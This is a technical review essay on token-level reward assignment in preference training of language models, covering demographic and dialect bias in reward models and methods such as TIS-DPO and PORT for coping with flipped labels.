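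The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with identical data, using their large process reward model in place of human annotators. Training on step labels again worked better. Part of the advantage came from solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which a check of the final answer marks as correct. Training on whole-solution labels worked noticeably better when the large model judged whether the entire solution was sound than when a program checked only the final answer, but still not as well as training on step labels.

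Human labels are no longer clearly better than automatic ones. Besides the SCAN result, Sun and colleagues found that 50,000 EpicPRM labels worked better than all of PRM800K for choosing among solutions from two small language models. With a third model, PRM800K worked better only when they used more than 500,000 of its labels. But SCAN's high rate of false alarms on hard problems is a reason to keep some human labels, at least for testing.

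The best process reward models in Ding and colleagues' comparison were trained on a combination of Monte Carlo labels and judgments from much larger language models, and scored 73.5 and 74.3 on ProcessBench. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 71.5 just by reading the solutions and looking for mistakes. Current models are far better at mathematics, so asking one to check each step is probably now more accurate than inferring the labels from whole-response results. But that model is a new annotator, and its own mistakes and biases end up in the labels.

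### What this means for preferences

Monte Carlo labels require a result for every continuation. Eight continuations for each step of a ten-step solution make 80 new solutions, which a program can quickly check against an answer key. If the original label is a preference, people would have to compare 80 new responses to score the steps of one response. A developer would almost certainly use a reward model instead, and any bias in it would affect every step. If the reward model penalizes the word "mate", a sentence would get a low score merely because chatty continuations containing that word tend to follow it.

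Differences of opinion would make the scores harder still to interpret. Suppose that after one opening sentence, the model always continues in a chatty style that 60% of readers prefer to a standard answer. After another, 60% of the time it writes something every reader prefers to the standard answer, and 40% of the time something every reader dislikes. Both openings would score 0.6, so the score wouldn't show whether readers' tastes differed or the model was unreliable after that opening.

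## Does demographic bias grow or shrink at the token level?

Six recent studies of demographic bias in reward models don't answer this question, because none measures the same bias in both whole responses and the token scores that a projection produces. They do show that reward models often score a response differently depending on its dialect or on a mention of someone's race or gender. Two also score words one at a time, but those scores measure something else.

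### Three ways to measure one bias

Suppose a reward model scores "The capital is Canberra." at 1.1 and "Mate, the capital is Canberra." at 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) At the whole-response level, the bias against "Mate" is 0.6 points.

A researcher could instead present "Mate" alone, as a complete reply to a question, and record its score. That score depends heavily on the question. "Mate" might score well as an answer to "Who would you call in a crisis?" and badly as an answer to a question about geography.

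We can also measure the credit that "Mate," receives within the response, which depends on the projection. Suppose the score is 0.1 for the prompt alone and 0.0 after "Mate,". RED rewards each change in score, so it gives "Mate," −0.1. The rest of the response earns 0.5, compared with 1.0 in the version without "Mate,", so most of the penalty falls on "the capital is Canberra", which is the same in both responses. ABC divides the final score according to attention, so if "Mate," gets 20% of the attention, it would receive a positive reward of 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.1.

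An auditor who checked only the credit for "Mate," would conclude that the bias had shrunk to a sixth of its size or reversed, but the whole response still loses 0.6 points. RED and ABC can move a bias between words but can't remove it, and more data won't average it out.

### Responses in African American English

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American English (which they call African American Language and others call African American Vernacular English), a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation. They translated the prompts and responses in 1,843 RewardBench preference pairs into this variety with software that applies grammar and spelling rules. For example, the software turned "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

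The reward models picked the better response 78% of the time in standard English and 74% of the time in the translations. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In the PIN example, one model correctly favored a refusal in standard English, but in the translation it favored a response that gave out a PIN.

Both responses in each translated pair were in the same dialect, so a uniform penalty on the dialect would have canceled out. The reward models were worse at telling good responses from bad ones in these pairs. For speakers of African American English, this has about the same effect as a higher flip rate, and any projection will pass the extra errors on to tokens.

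Mire and colleagues also compared the two versions of each response directly. The results depended heavily on who had written the dialect text. Cohen's d in the table is the average score gap in standard deviations, and a positive value means standard English scored higher.

| Texts | Cohen's d across the 17 models | Models favoring standard English | Models favoring African American English | No significant difference |
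|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated responses | +0.44 to +1.03 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written texts, mostly tweets | −0.65 to +0.34 | 6 | 9 | 2 |

Neither test is ideal. The evidence for a large penalty on whole responses comes from somewhat artificial dialect. Linguistics students who spoke the dialect had rated the spelling rules only 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalized odd spelling as well as dialect. The evidence against a large penalty comes from natural, human-written texts, but these weren't answers to anything, so the researchers had to set up an artificial task and score them with an empty prompt.

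In another test, the researchers changed only the dialect of the response. All 17 models gave higher scores to responses in standard English, even when the prompt was in African American English. The effect was nearly as large for those prompts (0.34 to 0.85) as for prompts in standard English (0.39 to 0.96). This would push a chatbot towards standard English whatever the user writes. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues (2025) in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that didn't. There is less reason to think anyone would want the lower accuracy.

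### "I am a woman."

A single sentence about the speaker can change a reward model's choice. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on several datasets, then added sentences such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." to the start of responses. Each reward model took two responses together as input and chose which was better.

One of these models, based on Llama 2 7B, was trained on data from Reddit's legal advice forum, where upvotes determined which answer counted as preferred. Given two copies of the same answer, it chose the copy with "I am a woman." added over the unchanged copy 98.8% of the time. It chose "I am a woman." over "I am a man." 90.5% of the time, and "I am black." over "I am white." 79% of the time.

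The added sentence could also outweigh the quality of the advice. The model normally picked the better of two different answers 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse answer lowered this to 61%.

Of the whole-text studies, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of particular words inside a response, because the researchers added a few words and changed nothing else. It doesn't show what reward a projection would give those words. As with "Mate," RED could assign much of the effect to the legal advice that follows.

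The direction of the bias depended on the dataset. Reward models trained on four Reddit forums favored responses with the added sentence "I am a woman." over those with "I am a man.", and favored both over responses with neither. They also tended to favor "I am black." over "I am Hispanic.", and "I am Hispanic." over "I am white." In dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, where language models had written the responses, the trained models favored responses with no added sentence about gender, and usually favored "I am white." over "I am black."

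Kumar and colleagues also tested the base models before any preference training. Their patterns of preferences differed, but became similar after training on the Reddit data, which is good evidence that these biases came mainly from the preference data. People who mention their identity in a legal advice thread may be describing their own experience of the problem, and other users may upvote them for that, so the result doesn't show that Reddit users were prejudiced in favor of women or Black people. The reward model could then have learned to reward the mention of identity even where it adds nothing.

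### The same response to a different person

Demographic details can also appear in the prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as black or white, or as female or male. They used 1,737 pairs for which the answer should be the same, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a Skywork reward model scored each response under both versions of the prompt. The researchers kept only responses that fit both prompts unchanged, so any difference in score had to come from the prompt.

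| Comparison | Average advantage under the white or male prompt | Responses written for the white or male prompt | Responses written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| White minus black | +0.24 | +0.33 | +0.15 |
| Male minus female | +0.24 | +0.38 | +0.09 |

The average advantage of 0.24 may do little harm in training. Reward models learn only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so their scores for different prompts needn't be on the same scale. Demir and colleagues trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. If every response to a prompt scores 0.24 higher, the average also rises by 0.24, and the advantage cancels out.

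The advantage doesn't cancel in every set of token scores. ABC's raw rewards for a response would sum to 0.24 more under the white or male prompt, with the difference spread across the response's tokens. RED would remove the advantage if the reward model already scored that prompt higher before any response, but not if the advantage appeared only once the response began.

The difference between the last two columns matters more. Responses scored better under the prompt they were written for, with an average bonus of about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus varies between responses to the same prompt, so GRPO doesn't cancel it, and training can teach a model to answer the two groups differently. This appears to have happened with ordinary GRPO, which made the model more helpful but also widened the gap between demographic groups on a test of yes-or-no decisions. AI judges also found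 more unrequested remarks about race or gender, and more differences in tone and advice.

The researchers then tried to remove the bias token by token, penalizing the model for assigning different next-token probabilities under the two prompts after the same preceding text. The resulting model did well on multiple-choice tests, but in open-ended answers it still inserted short phrases about the person's race or gender, and its answers to the two prompts grew more different as they went on.

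A small difference at each token can become a large one over a response. If a model has a 0.1% chance of starting such a remark at each token, about 39% of its 500-token answers will contain one, even though each token's probabilities look almost unbiased. Demir and colleagues' penalty discouraged differences without eliminating them, so their result is consistent with this explanation, although they didn't measure it directly.

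### Whose opinions score well?

Reward models also differ in how closely their scores match the opinions of different groups. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models with 60 demographic groups' answers to 493 Pew Research Center survey questions. For each question, Elle converted a model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and measured how far these were from each group's answers.

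Some reward models matched people's opinions much more closely overall than others, but the order of demographic groups from closest to furthest match was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. Telling a model which group to answer for made little difference, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15.

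The shared ranking may be weaker evidence about values than it seems. Converting scores to percentages makes small differences in score look nearly even, so a reward model with only weak preferences between answers would look most like whichever group was most evenly divided. Several such models would rank the groups alike without sharing anyone's views. Comparing only which answer each model scored highest would help rule this out.

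Elle's stereotype tests gave less consistent results. Some reward models favored sentences that repeated a stereotype over sentences that contradicted it, while others showed no clear preference. All these tests used complete answers, so they can't show which words raised or lowered a score.

### Every token as a one-word reply

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. The vocabularies held about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma.

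In the two models whose rankings they discuss most closely, words such as "love" and "freedom" ranked highest. Slurs, words for violence and fragments of computer code ranked near the bottom, but so did ordinary words for groups of people, such as "homosexuals".

To see whether people would rank such terms as low as the reward models did, the researchers used data from a website where 12,515 users had compared more than 7,000 things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. The users, who weren't a representative sample, ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

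Christian and colleagues suggest that this could be a side effect of training for harmlessness. Hateful responses often mention minority groups, and annotators rightly reject them. If few good responses in the data mention those groups, a reward model can learn to penalize the groups' names as well as the hatred. This explanation fits particularly well with the finding that "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring two-token replies both to a prompt for the greatest thing ever and to one for the worst. If the model had learned only a negative association with Jews, rather than to avoid the subject, it should have scored the word higher in reply to the second prompt.

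This remains a hypothesis because developers publish too little about their training data for others to check it. Training the same reward model with and without the harmlessness data would test it directly. If the hypothesis is right, the bias arose because training spread the penalty for a hateful response over all its words, not because the annotators made mistakes or were prejudiced.

Single-token scores also mix several effects. In eight of the ten models, more common words scored higher on this prompt, and five still showed the effect after the researchers accounted for how positive the words were. A low score could therefore mean that a word is rare or that it makes a poor one-word reply. It doesn't show how "homosexuals" would score in a good answer about the history of marriage law.

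### Dialect words alone and dialect questions

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) used the same method to study dialects. It compared matched texts in standard American English and five other varieties, and collected the tokens that appeared in only one version, such as "calculate" and "regardless" in standard English and "wanna" and "lil" in dialect. Ten reward models then scored each token as a reply to nearly the same question about the greatest thing ever.

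The dialect tokens scored an average of 0.55 points higher than the standard ones, or about 0.27 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.79 points for Singaporean English, 0.73 for Chicano English, 0.50 for African American English and 0.29 for Appalachian English. Indian English showed no clear difference overall, although one Gemma-based model scored Indian English tokens 2.15 points below the standard ones.

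For whole texts, Elle used 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both standard and African American English. The reward models scored each problem's correct answer twice, once after each version of the question. The table shows the score for standard English minus the score for African American English.

| Test | Average difference | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens, all dialects | −0.55 | Dialect |
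| Algorithm problems | +0.43 | Standard English |
| Math problems | +0.04 | No significant difference |
| Logic problems | −0.08 | Dialect |
| Planning problems | −0.14 | Dialect |

The whole-text differences were small, with effect sizes of at most 0.25. They varied between reward models, from −0.22 to +0.48. The research institute Ai2 built two reward models on different versions of the same Llama model. The one built on the pretrained version scored standard English 0.41 higher than the dialect, while the one built on the version trained to follow instructions scored the dialect 0.19 higher.

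Elle concludes that the bias depends on context and doesn't come from a simple penalty on dialect words. The second part is well supported, since the dialect words did better alone. But the two tests can't show whether bias grows or shrinks between whole texts and tokens, because they differ in more than the amount of text. The token test compares different replies to a single question, which asks for the greatest thing ever. The whole-text test uses reasoning problems, and it changes the question while keeping the reply fixed.

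The whole-text gap also compares scores under two different prompts, so it has the same weakness as the 0.24-point advantage in Demir and colleagues' study. A constant preference for questions in standard English would cancel in GRPO and DPO, which compare answers to the same prompt. Since the answer was identical each time, it also contained no dialect words for a projection to penalize.

The token gap may have little to do with dialect either. "Calculate" is a bad answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?" in any variety of English, while "lil" sounds affectionate, and Christian and colleagues had already found that positive words score higher on this kind of prompt. Comparing matched words, such as "little" and "lil", would remove much of this problem. The paper's extremely small p-values shouldn't add much confidence, because the pooled tests treat all the scores as independent even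 though the ten reward models scored many of the same tokens.

### More tokens for the same word

*The Dialect Tax* also shows that tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens for language models, cut some dialects into more pieces than others. Elle tried seven tokenizers and found that African American English needed, on average, about seven more tokens per 100 words than standard English. A tokenizer might keep "building" whole but cut "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe. Appalachian and Chicano English also needed more tokens, while Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer.

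This can change how much credit a word receives. Yin and colleagues' segment method divides a segment's reward evenly among its tokens. Suppose the reward model gives "building houses" and "buildin' houses" the same segment score of −0.5.

| Segment | Tokens | Reward per token | Reward for "building" or "buildin'" | Reward for "houses" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "building houses" | 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
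| "buildin' houses" | 4 | −0.125 | −0.375 | −0.125 |

Here the reward model has no bias, but the dialect spelling gets 1.5 times the penalty of the standard one. If the score were +0.5, the dialect spelling would get a larger reward instead. An auditor comparing individual tokens would conclude that the dialect spelling is penalized less, because each piece of "buildin'" has a smaller penalty than "building". Comparisons between dialects should therefore add up the token scores within each word first.

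DPO pushes equally on every token, so "buildin'" gets three pushes and "building" gets one. This could strengthen what the model learns from a label, fair or unfair, though the apostrophe may already be so predictable that pushing on it has very little effect. RED is less sensitive to how a word is split, because its rewards for the three pieces add up to the change in score over the whole word.

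For most words the effect is probably small. If a reward model subtracted 0.002 points for every token, seven extra tokens would lower the score of a 100-word answer by only 0.014 points. The risk is greater for words that mark a dialect, because tokenizers split unusual spellings into pieces.

Uneven splitting doesn't explain the other disadvantages that Elle measured, however. Language models' accuracy on the reasoning problems was 1.5 to 5.7 points lower in African American English than in standard English. Elle then had nine smaller models read the problems one character at a time, which removes the usual splitting. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four.

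### Annotators, pretraining or projection?

A biased token score can come from the labels, from the language model underlying the reward model, or from the projection of whole-response preferences onto tokens. The remedy depends on the source.

The best evidence that the bias comes from the labels is Kumar and colleagues' finding that different base models ended up with similar biases after training on the same preferences. Mire and colleagues found that preference datasets contain little African American English, which could lower accuracy even if no annotator were prejudiced. But prejudice in the labels is also a real possibility. Mire and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that tweets in African American English were more likely to be labeled offensive.

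To trace such prejudice to particular words, researchers would need to know who the annotators were and which passages they objected to. Hate-speech datasets in which annotators highlight the offensive words could provide this information if they also record the annotators' backgrounds. Researchers could then check whether people who don't speak a dialect highlight its ordinary words more often than people who do.

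Pretraining clearly contributes some biases, at least in values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "friends". The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43. Two reward models differed in this way even though the same developer had trained them on the same preferences. The next-token probabilities of the original pretrained models showed the same difference. It also persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with different sources and amounts of preference data.

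These results seem to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding that preference training made the base models more alike. They could both be true if preference data changes a base model's leanings where many labels bear on them and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. Few annotators have to choose between "success" and "friends". Few preference pairs contain much African American English either, so a base model's treatment of dialect could also persist through preference training. Elle found that pretrained models predicted text in African American English less well, and that training updates from the African American English and standard English versions of a problem were less alike than updates from two unrelated problems in standard English.

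Christian and colleagues calculated the same kind of log-ratio as DPO's token rewards, but between Llama and Gemma, and found that junk tokens neither model would ever produce could get very large values. To correct for this, they had to give more weight to tokens that at least one model was likely to produce. Dialect words are often improbable too, so large DPO rewards on them in an audit could be meaningless.

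There are worked examples of the projection itself, such as "Mate" and "buildin'", but no measurements of it in these studies. The missing experiment would need no new labels, because Mire and colleagues already have pairs of responses that differ only in dialect. Researchers could record the gap in reward that one model gives two responses to the same prompt, then apply RED and ABC to both and add up how much of the gap falls on the words that differ and how much on the words they share.

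The answer would matter for training because a penalty on the dialect words would teach a model to avoid them on every subject, while a penalty on the shared words would teach it to treat the same correct content as worse in one dialect than in another. The researchers could find out which does more damage by training a model on each set of token rewards and comparing both with a model trained on whole-response scores.

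## Can weighting tokens separately repair noisy preferences?

Token weights seem to make training less sensitive to randomly flipped labels, but they don't identify which labels are wrong, and much of their benefit appears even when nobody has added errors to the data. Researchers flipped the labels themselves in these experiments, so the results are little evidence of how token weights handle sincere disagreement.

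### Correcting the whole pair

Older corrections treat each preference pair as a unit. Write L(A over B) for the DPO loss when the label favors A, and ε for the flip rate. *Label smoothing* treats each label as probably right:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) · L(A over B) + ε · L(B over A).

Label smoothing keeps the model from becoming overconfident in any label, but it doesn't undo the flips. If everyone prefers A and annotators flip 30% of their labels, 70% of the labels favor A. Smoothing by 30% lowers the model's target to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, which is further from the true 100%.

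Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts the second term instead of adding it, and rescales the result:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) · L(A over B) − ε · L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε).

At a flip rate of 30%, this is 1.75 times the loss for the given label minus 0.75 times the loss for the opposite label. Its average over correct and flipped labels equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels. The table shows the push on each token's log-probability in units of β. Positive numbers favor the truly better response.

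| Loss, with 30% flips | Correct label, margin 0 | Flipped label, margin 0 | Average, margin 0 | Average, margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Label smoothing | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.08 | −0.37 |
| Robust DPO | +1.25 | −1.25 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| DPO on clean labels | +0.50 | none | +0.50 | +0.05 |

Robust DPO corrects for label noise on average by pushing the model harder towards the given label on every pair, including pairs whose labels are flipped. This push never falls below 0.75β, however large the margin becomes, so if a large model fits pairs individually, it will keep strengthening the wrong answers it has memorized.

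Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to decide which of two texts was more positive. They dropped close pairs, so nearly every remaining pair had a clear right answer, and then flipped 40% of the labels. The trained models' reviews scored 0.88 out of 1 with DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with robust DPO, which matched DPO's score when trained on clean labels. On real dialogue preferences with no added flips, robust DPO improved a Llama 2 model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for label smoothing.

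The method requires the flip rate as an input and assumes it is the same for every pair. In practice, developers try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data. Of the four values tried on the dialogues, 10% worked best.

A wrong value of ε, the label-error rate that robust DPO assumes, can do harm when annotators sincerely disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A, 40% prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. If a developer sets ε to 30%, robust DPO treats some of the labels favoring B as errors and trains the model toward a 75% preference for A. At 40%, it trains the model toward a 100% preference for A.

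Other methods give each pair its own weight. Qu and colleagues show what such weights can achieve. Let q be the share of labels that favor A, and let g_A and g_B be the weights that the pair gets when its label favors A or B. The margin that minimizes the weighted loss is

ln(q / (1 − q)) + ln(g_A / g_B).

If the two weights are equal, the second term is zero and the flips still distort the margin. Giving a suspicious pair less weight therefore reduces its influence on other pairs but doesn't correct its own target. If 30% flips have reduced a 90% preference for A to 66%, correcting it requires giving labels for A about 4.6 times the weight of labels for B. Setting such weights requires some estimate of which response is better.

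Qu and colleagues train a small network to set the weights without any clean labels. They translate the prompt into Chinese and back, and reward the network for weights that keep the model's preference between the two responses stable. This could expose a preference that changes with the prompt's wording, but it would miss a steady bias against "mate".

### Token weights from two opposed models

*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) estimates a separate weight for every token. The weights are meant to correct for the difference between the real dataset and an ideal one, in which every next token has the same expected reward and so can be weighted equally.

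In the best-performing version, they train two extra models, one with DPO on the preference labels and one with DPO on the same labels reversed. If these models assign a token the probabilities π⁺ and π⁻, its weight is

exp( μ · log(π⁺/π⁻) ), with the logarithm limited to between −0.5 and 1.5.

The number μ is 1 in the preferred response and −1 in the rejected one. Suppose the first model gives "Canberra" twice the probability that the second model does, and gives "Sydney" half the probability that the second does.

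| Token | Weight if the label is correct | Weight if the label is flipped |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| "Sydney" | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| "is", equally likely in both models | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These weights would reduce the damage from a flipped label, because the words that distinguish the answers would then get less influence. However, the two models learn from the same noisy labels as the final model. They can detect a random flip if most other labels are correct, but if annotators consistently mark down "mate", both models will learn that pattern, and "mate" will get extra weight in rejected responses.

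Liu and colleagues tested the method by swapping the responses in 20% of the pairs in a safety dataset. They then used a separate classifier to measure how often the trained LLaMA2-7B models gave safe answers to harmful requests.

| Method | Safe answers, no added flips | Safe answers, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 65.2% |
| TIS-DPO | 96.7% | 93.2% |

TIS-DPO gives much safer models than DPO in both columns. It is also more robust when measured by the drop in safety rate, which was 3.5 points compared with 9.2 for DPO. But its share of unsafe answers roughly doubled, from 3.3% to 6.8%, while DPO's rose by about a third, so it is less robust in relative terms.

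Most of TIS-DPO's advantage existed before the researchers flipped any labels. It led by 22 points without the flips and by 28 with them. The original dataset presumably contains some errors, so handling those could account for part of the 22 points. The weights could also help by directing training towards words that matter for safety, even when every label is correct. The choice of weights clearly matters, since setting them all to 1 gave 74.9% and choosing them at random gave 21%.

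### Do uneven token rewards mean a noisy label?

TIS-DPO has a theoretical motivation that would connect token-level rewards directly to label noise. Liu and colleagues argue that the more token rewards fluctuate within a response, the more likely the data is to be noisy. Let S_A and S_B be the average token rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, and let Δ be the expected difference between them. If the responses have n_A and n_B tokens, and their token rewards lie in ranges of width c_A and c_B, then

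P(S_A ≤ S_B) ≤ exp( −2Δ² / (c_A²/n_A + c_B²/n_B) ).

The left side is the probability that the preferred response has the lower average, termed data noise in the paper. Wider ranges increase the right side, but the right side is an upper bound, so a larger value doesn't imply more noise.

Suppose both responses have 100 tokens. The preferred one's rewards alternate between +2.0 and −1.8, and the other's between +1.8 and −2.0. The averages are always +0.1 and −0.1, so the preferred response never has the lower average, yet the upper bound on the probability that it does is still 76%. If the same averages came from rewards in a range of width 0.4, the bound would be practically zero, though the true probability is zero in both cases.

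Annotators may find it easier to choose between answers when rewards are uneven across tokens. An answer with one glaring mistake has a large negative reward on a few words and almost none on the rest, and most annotators will readily reject it. Two bland answers of similar quality can be very hard to choose between, even when each has uniform rewards.

The proof also needs the token rewards to vary independently, which is unrealistic for text, since a response that names the wrong city will often go on to describe it. And the event in the theorem isn't an annotator's mistake. An annotator who values one crucial fact above everything else could correctly choose a response with a lower average. (The sentence that follows the theorem also claims that a larger difference in average rewards means *more* noise, although the formula gives the opposite.)

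Nguyen, Phi and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument for *CTPD*, a later method that transfers preferences from a large model to a small one that splits text into different tokens. The method matches the shortest spans of text that start and end at a token boundary in both models, and computes one weight for each span. They restate the theorem for these spans, make the independence assumption explicit, and posit that large fluctuations in span rewards indicate label noise.

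An 8-billion-parameter student trained with CTPD averaged 67.4 across six standard benchmarks, compared with 66.2 for TIS-DPO. The average fell to 65.3 when Nguyen and colleagues used the student instead of the stronger teacher as the reference model, so much of the gain seems to come from the teacher. They ran no experiment with noisy labels.

### PORT's ideal weight

PORT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, has a more direct link to label errors. They define *gradient bias* as the difference between the average update on noisy labels and the average update on clean ones:

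gradient bias = average over pairs of η × (gradient with the label reversed − gradient with the correct label).

Here η is the probability that annotators flip that pair's label, and a gradient is the direction and strength of the change that training on a pair makes to the model's parameters. The bias is the sum of the changes that flips cause, each weighted by the flip's probability.

Like TIS-DPO, PORT multiplies each token's term in the margin by a weight. Low weights on influential tokens in doubtful pairs reduce the effect of flips. But uneven weights also distort what the model learns from correct labels, so the ideal weights have to balance the two. The total error is too complicated to minimize directly, so Zhu and colleagues minimize an upper bound on it and get

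ideal weight ∝ exp(−λ · η · Gₜ).

Gₜ is the size of the gradient at position t, or roughly how strongly the tokens there can move the model's parameters. λ sets how sharply the weights fall. With λ = 1 and some invented values, the formula gives these relative weights:

| Flip probability of the pair | Weak influence (Gₜ = 1) | Strong influence (Gₜ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.22 |

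The flip probability is the same for every token in a pair, because the annotator gave one label to the whole pair. Zhu and colleagues write of "corrupted tokens", but a flipped label reverses the training signal for every token, and tokens differ only in how much harm that reversal does.

If every pair has the same flip probability, the formula for the ideal weight can only discount influential tokens across all pairs. "Canberra" is probably more influential than "is", so it would lose more weight even in the pairs where the annotator was right.

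For a constant flip rate, Zhu and colleagues can guarantee that slightly uneven weights reduce the bias only once the average of σ(−m), where m is the margin, falls below the flip rate. That average is 0.5 at the start of training, so the guarantee does not yet hold for any flip rate under 50%. With 30% flips, it takes effect when margins reach about 0.85, which is also where the flips reduce ordinary DPO's average push on the margin to zero. Before then, as they acknowledge, the weights remove more useful signal than noise. The guarantee can start earlier if annotators make more mistakes on close pairs and are less certain than the model.

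### A percentile rank in place of the ideal

Developers don't know the flip probability, and measuring the gradient for every token would be expensive. PORT therefore replaces both with something that the model computes anyway. It collects the probabilities of all the tokens in a batch of pairs and gives each token a percentile rank, from 0 for the least likely to 1 for the most likely. The weight at position t is

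γ · exp( −ρ · (rank of the rejected token − rank of the preferred token) ).

PORT lowers the weight when the rejected token is much more likely than the preferred one, because this suggests that the label is wrong. This matches the explanation in the paper's text, but the overview diagram has the opposite sign.

Zhu and colleagues checked the substitute by comparing the difference in ranks with the quantity it stands for, the flip probability times the size of the gradient. The correlation over 8,752 tokens was 0.45, which they call strong, though the difference in ranks accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

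Comparing tokens by position is also a problem because the two texts aren't aligned. In the Canberra pair, the sixth tokens are "Canberra" and "mate", so PORT would compare their ranks and give both the same weight. Adding "Well," to the start of one response would change nearly all the comparisons without changing what either response claims. The comparison makes more sense when two responses match until the crucial word, as in "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

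The substitute also breaks the theory's assumption that the weight stays the same when the two responses trade places. With the paper's settings, γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, a rejected token at rank 0.9 and a preferred token at rank 0.3 get a weight of 1.25. Reversing the label raises the weight to 1.80. This dependence on the label is probably useful, since Qu and colleagues' formula shows that weights must depend on the label's direction to correct the target. But it means the theorem about gradient bias doesn't cover the weights PORT actually uses.

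With these settings, every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02, so every token gets more weight than in ordinary DPO, typically about 1.5 times as much. If every weight were exactly 1.5, PORT would be ordinary DPO with β raised from 0.1 to 0.15.

Zhu and colleagues' search over settings suggests that this overall scale matters more than the differences between tokens. They measured how strongly the model favored the truly better responses on held-out pairs. Raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the score from 0.09 to 0.31, while raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 at the best γ increased it only from 0.29 to 0.31. They don't report a run with ρ = 0, which would have shown how well the scale works alone, or a run of DPO with β = 0.15.

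### PORT's results with flipped labels

Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, and trained two models with each method. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from. The table gives average win rates over three runs. SamS chooses which pairs to train on in each batch, and β-DPO changes β during training.

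| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| Label smoothing | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| Robust DPO | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| β-DPO | 63.2% | 50.2% |
| SamS | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| PORT | 67.6% | 53.6% |

PORT beat DPO by about 11 points on LLaMA2-7B and 7 points on Qwen3-4B. It beat the best filter by 2.8 points on LLaMA2-7B, where its own runs had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and did not beat it on Qwen3-4B. So whole-pair methods can achieve most or all of the improvement.

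The researchers also trained LLaMA2-7B on Anthropic's harmlessness preferences with different proportions of the labels flipped. They then used a classifier to rate the models' answers to 100 test prompts as safe or unsafe.

| Labels flipped | DPO | SamS | β-DPO | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 53% | 54% | 56% |
| 30% | 42% | 53% | 51% | 55% |
| 40% | 38% | 46% | 47% | 53% |

PORT's safety rate fell by 3 points between the lowest and highest flip rates, while DPO's fell by 7. But the test used 100 prompts, so the 95% interval around a safety rate of 53% runs from about 43% to 63%. PORT's lead over DPO is probably real, since it appears at every flip rate. Its leads of 2 to 7 points over SamS and β-DPO could easily be due to chance.

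GPT-4's win rates on the same prompts add little because they follow the safety rates almost exactly. All three models with a safety rate of 48% have a win rate of 61.8%, which would be a surprising coincidence if the two rates came from separate judgments.

A high safety rate also doesn't guarantee sensible answers. In one example, a user asks how to take their sister for a walk by the river and push her in. The PORT model responds with a long, cheerful account of Mother's Day, including lunch, a drive and a visit to a winery. The classifier correctly counts this as harmless, but nobody would want a chatbot to respond this way.

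### A penalty that should make flips worse

*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) leaves the DPO loss unchanged and adds a penalty on tokens in the rejected response that have become much more likely under the model than under the reference model. The penalty applies to tokens whose increase exceeds a threshold set some distance above the median increase, and it grows during training.

They flipped 20% of the labels and measured the fall in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions.

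| Method | Fall in win rate with 20% flips |
|---|---|
| DPO | 8.7% |
| TIS-DPO | 5.4% |
| T-REG, which uses token rewards that the model generates itself | 4.1% |
| TLRS-DPO | 2.9% |

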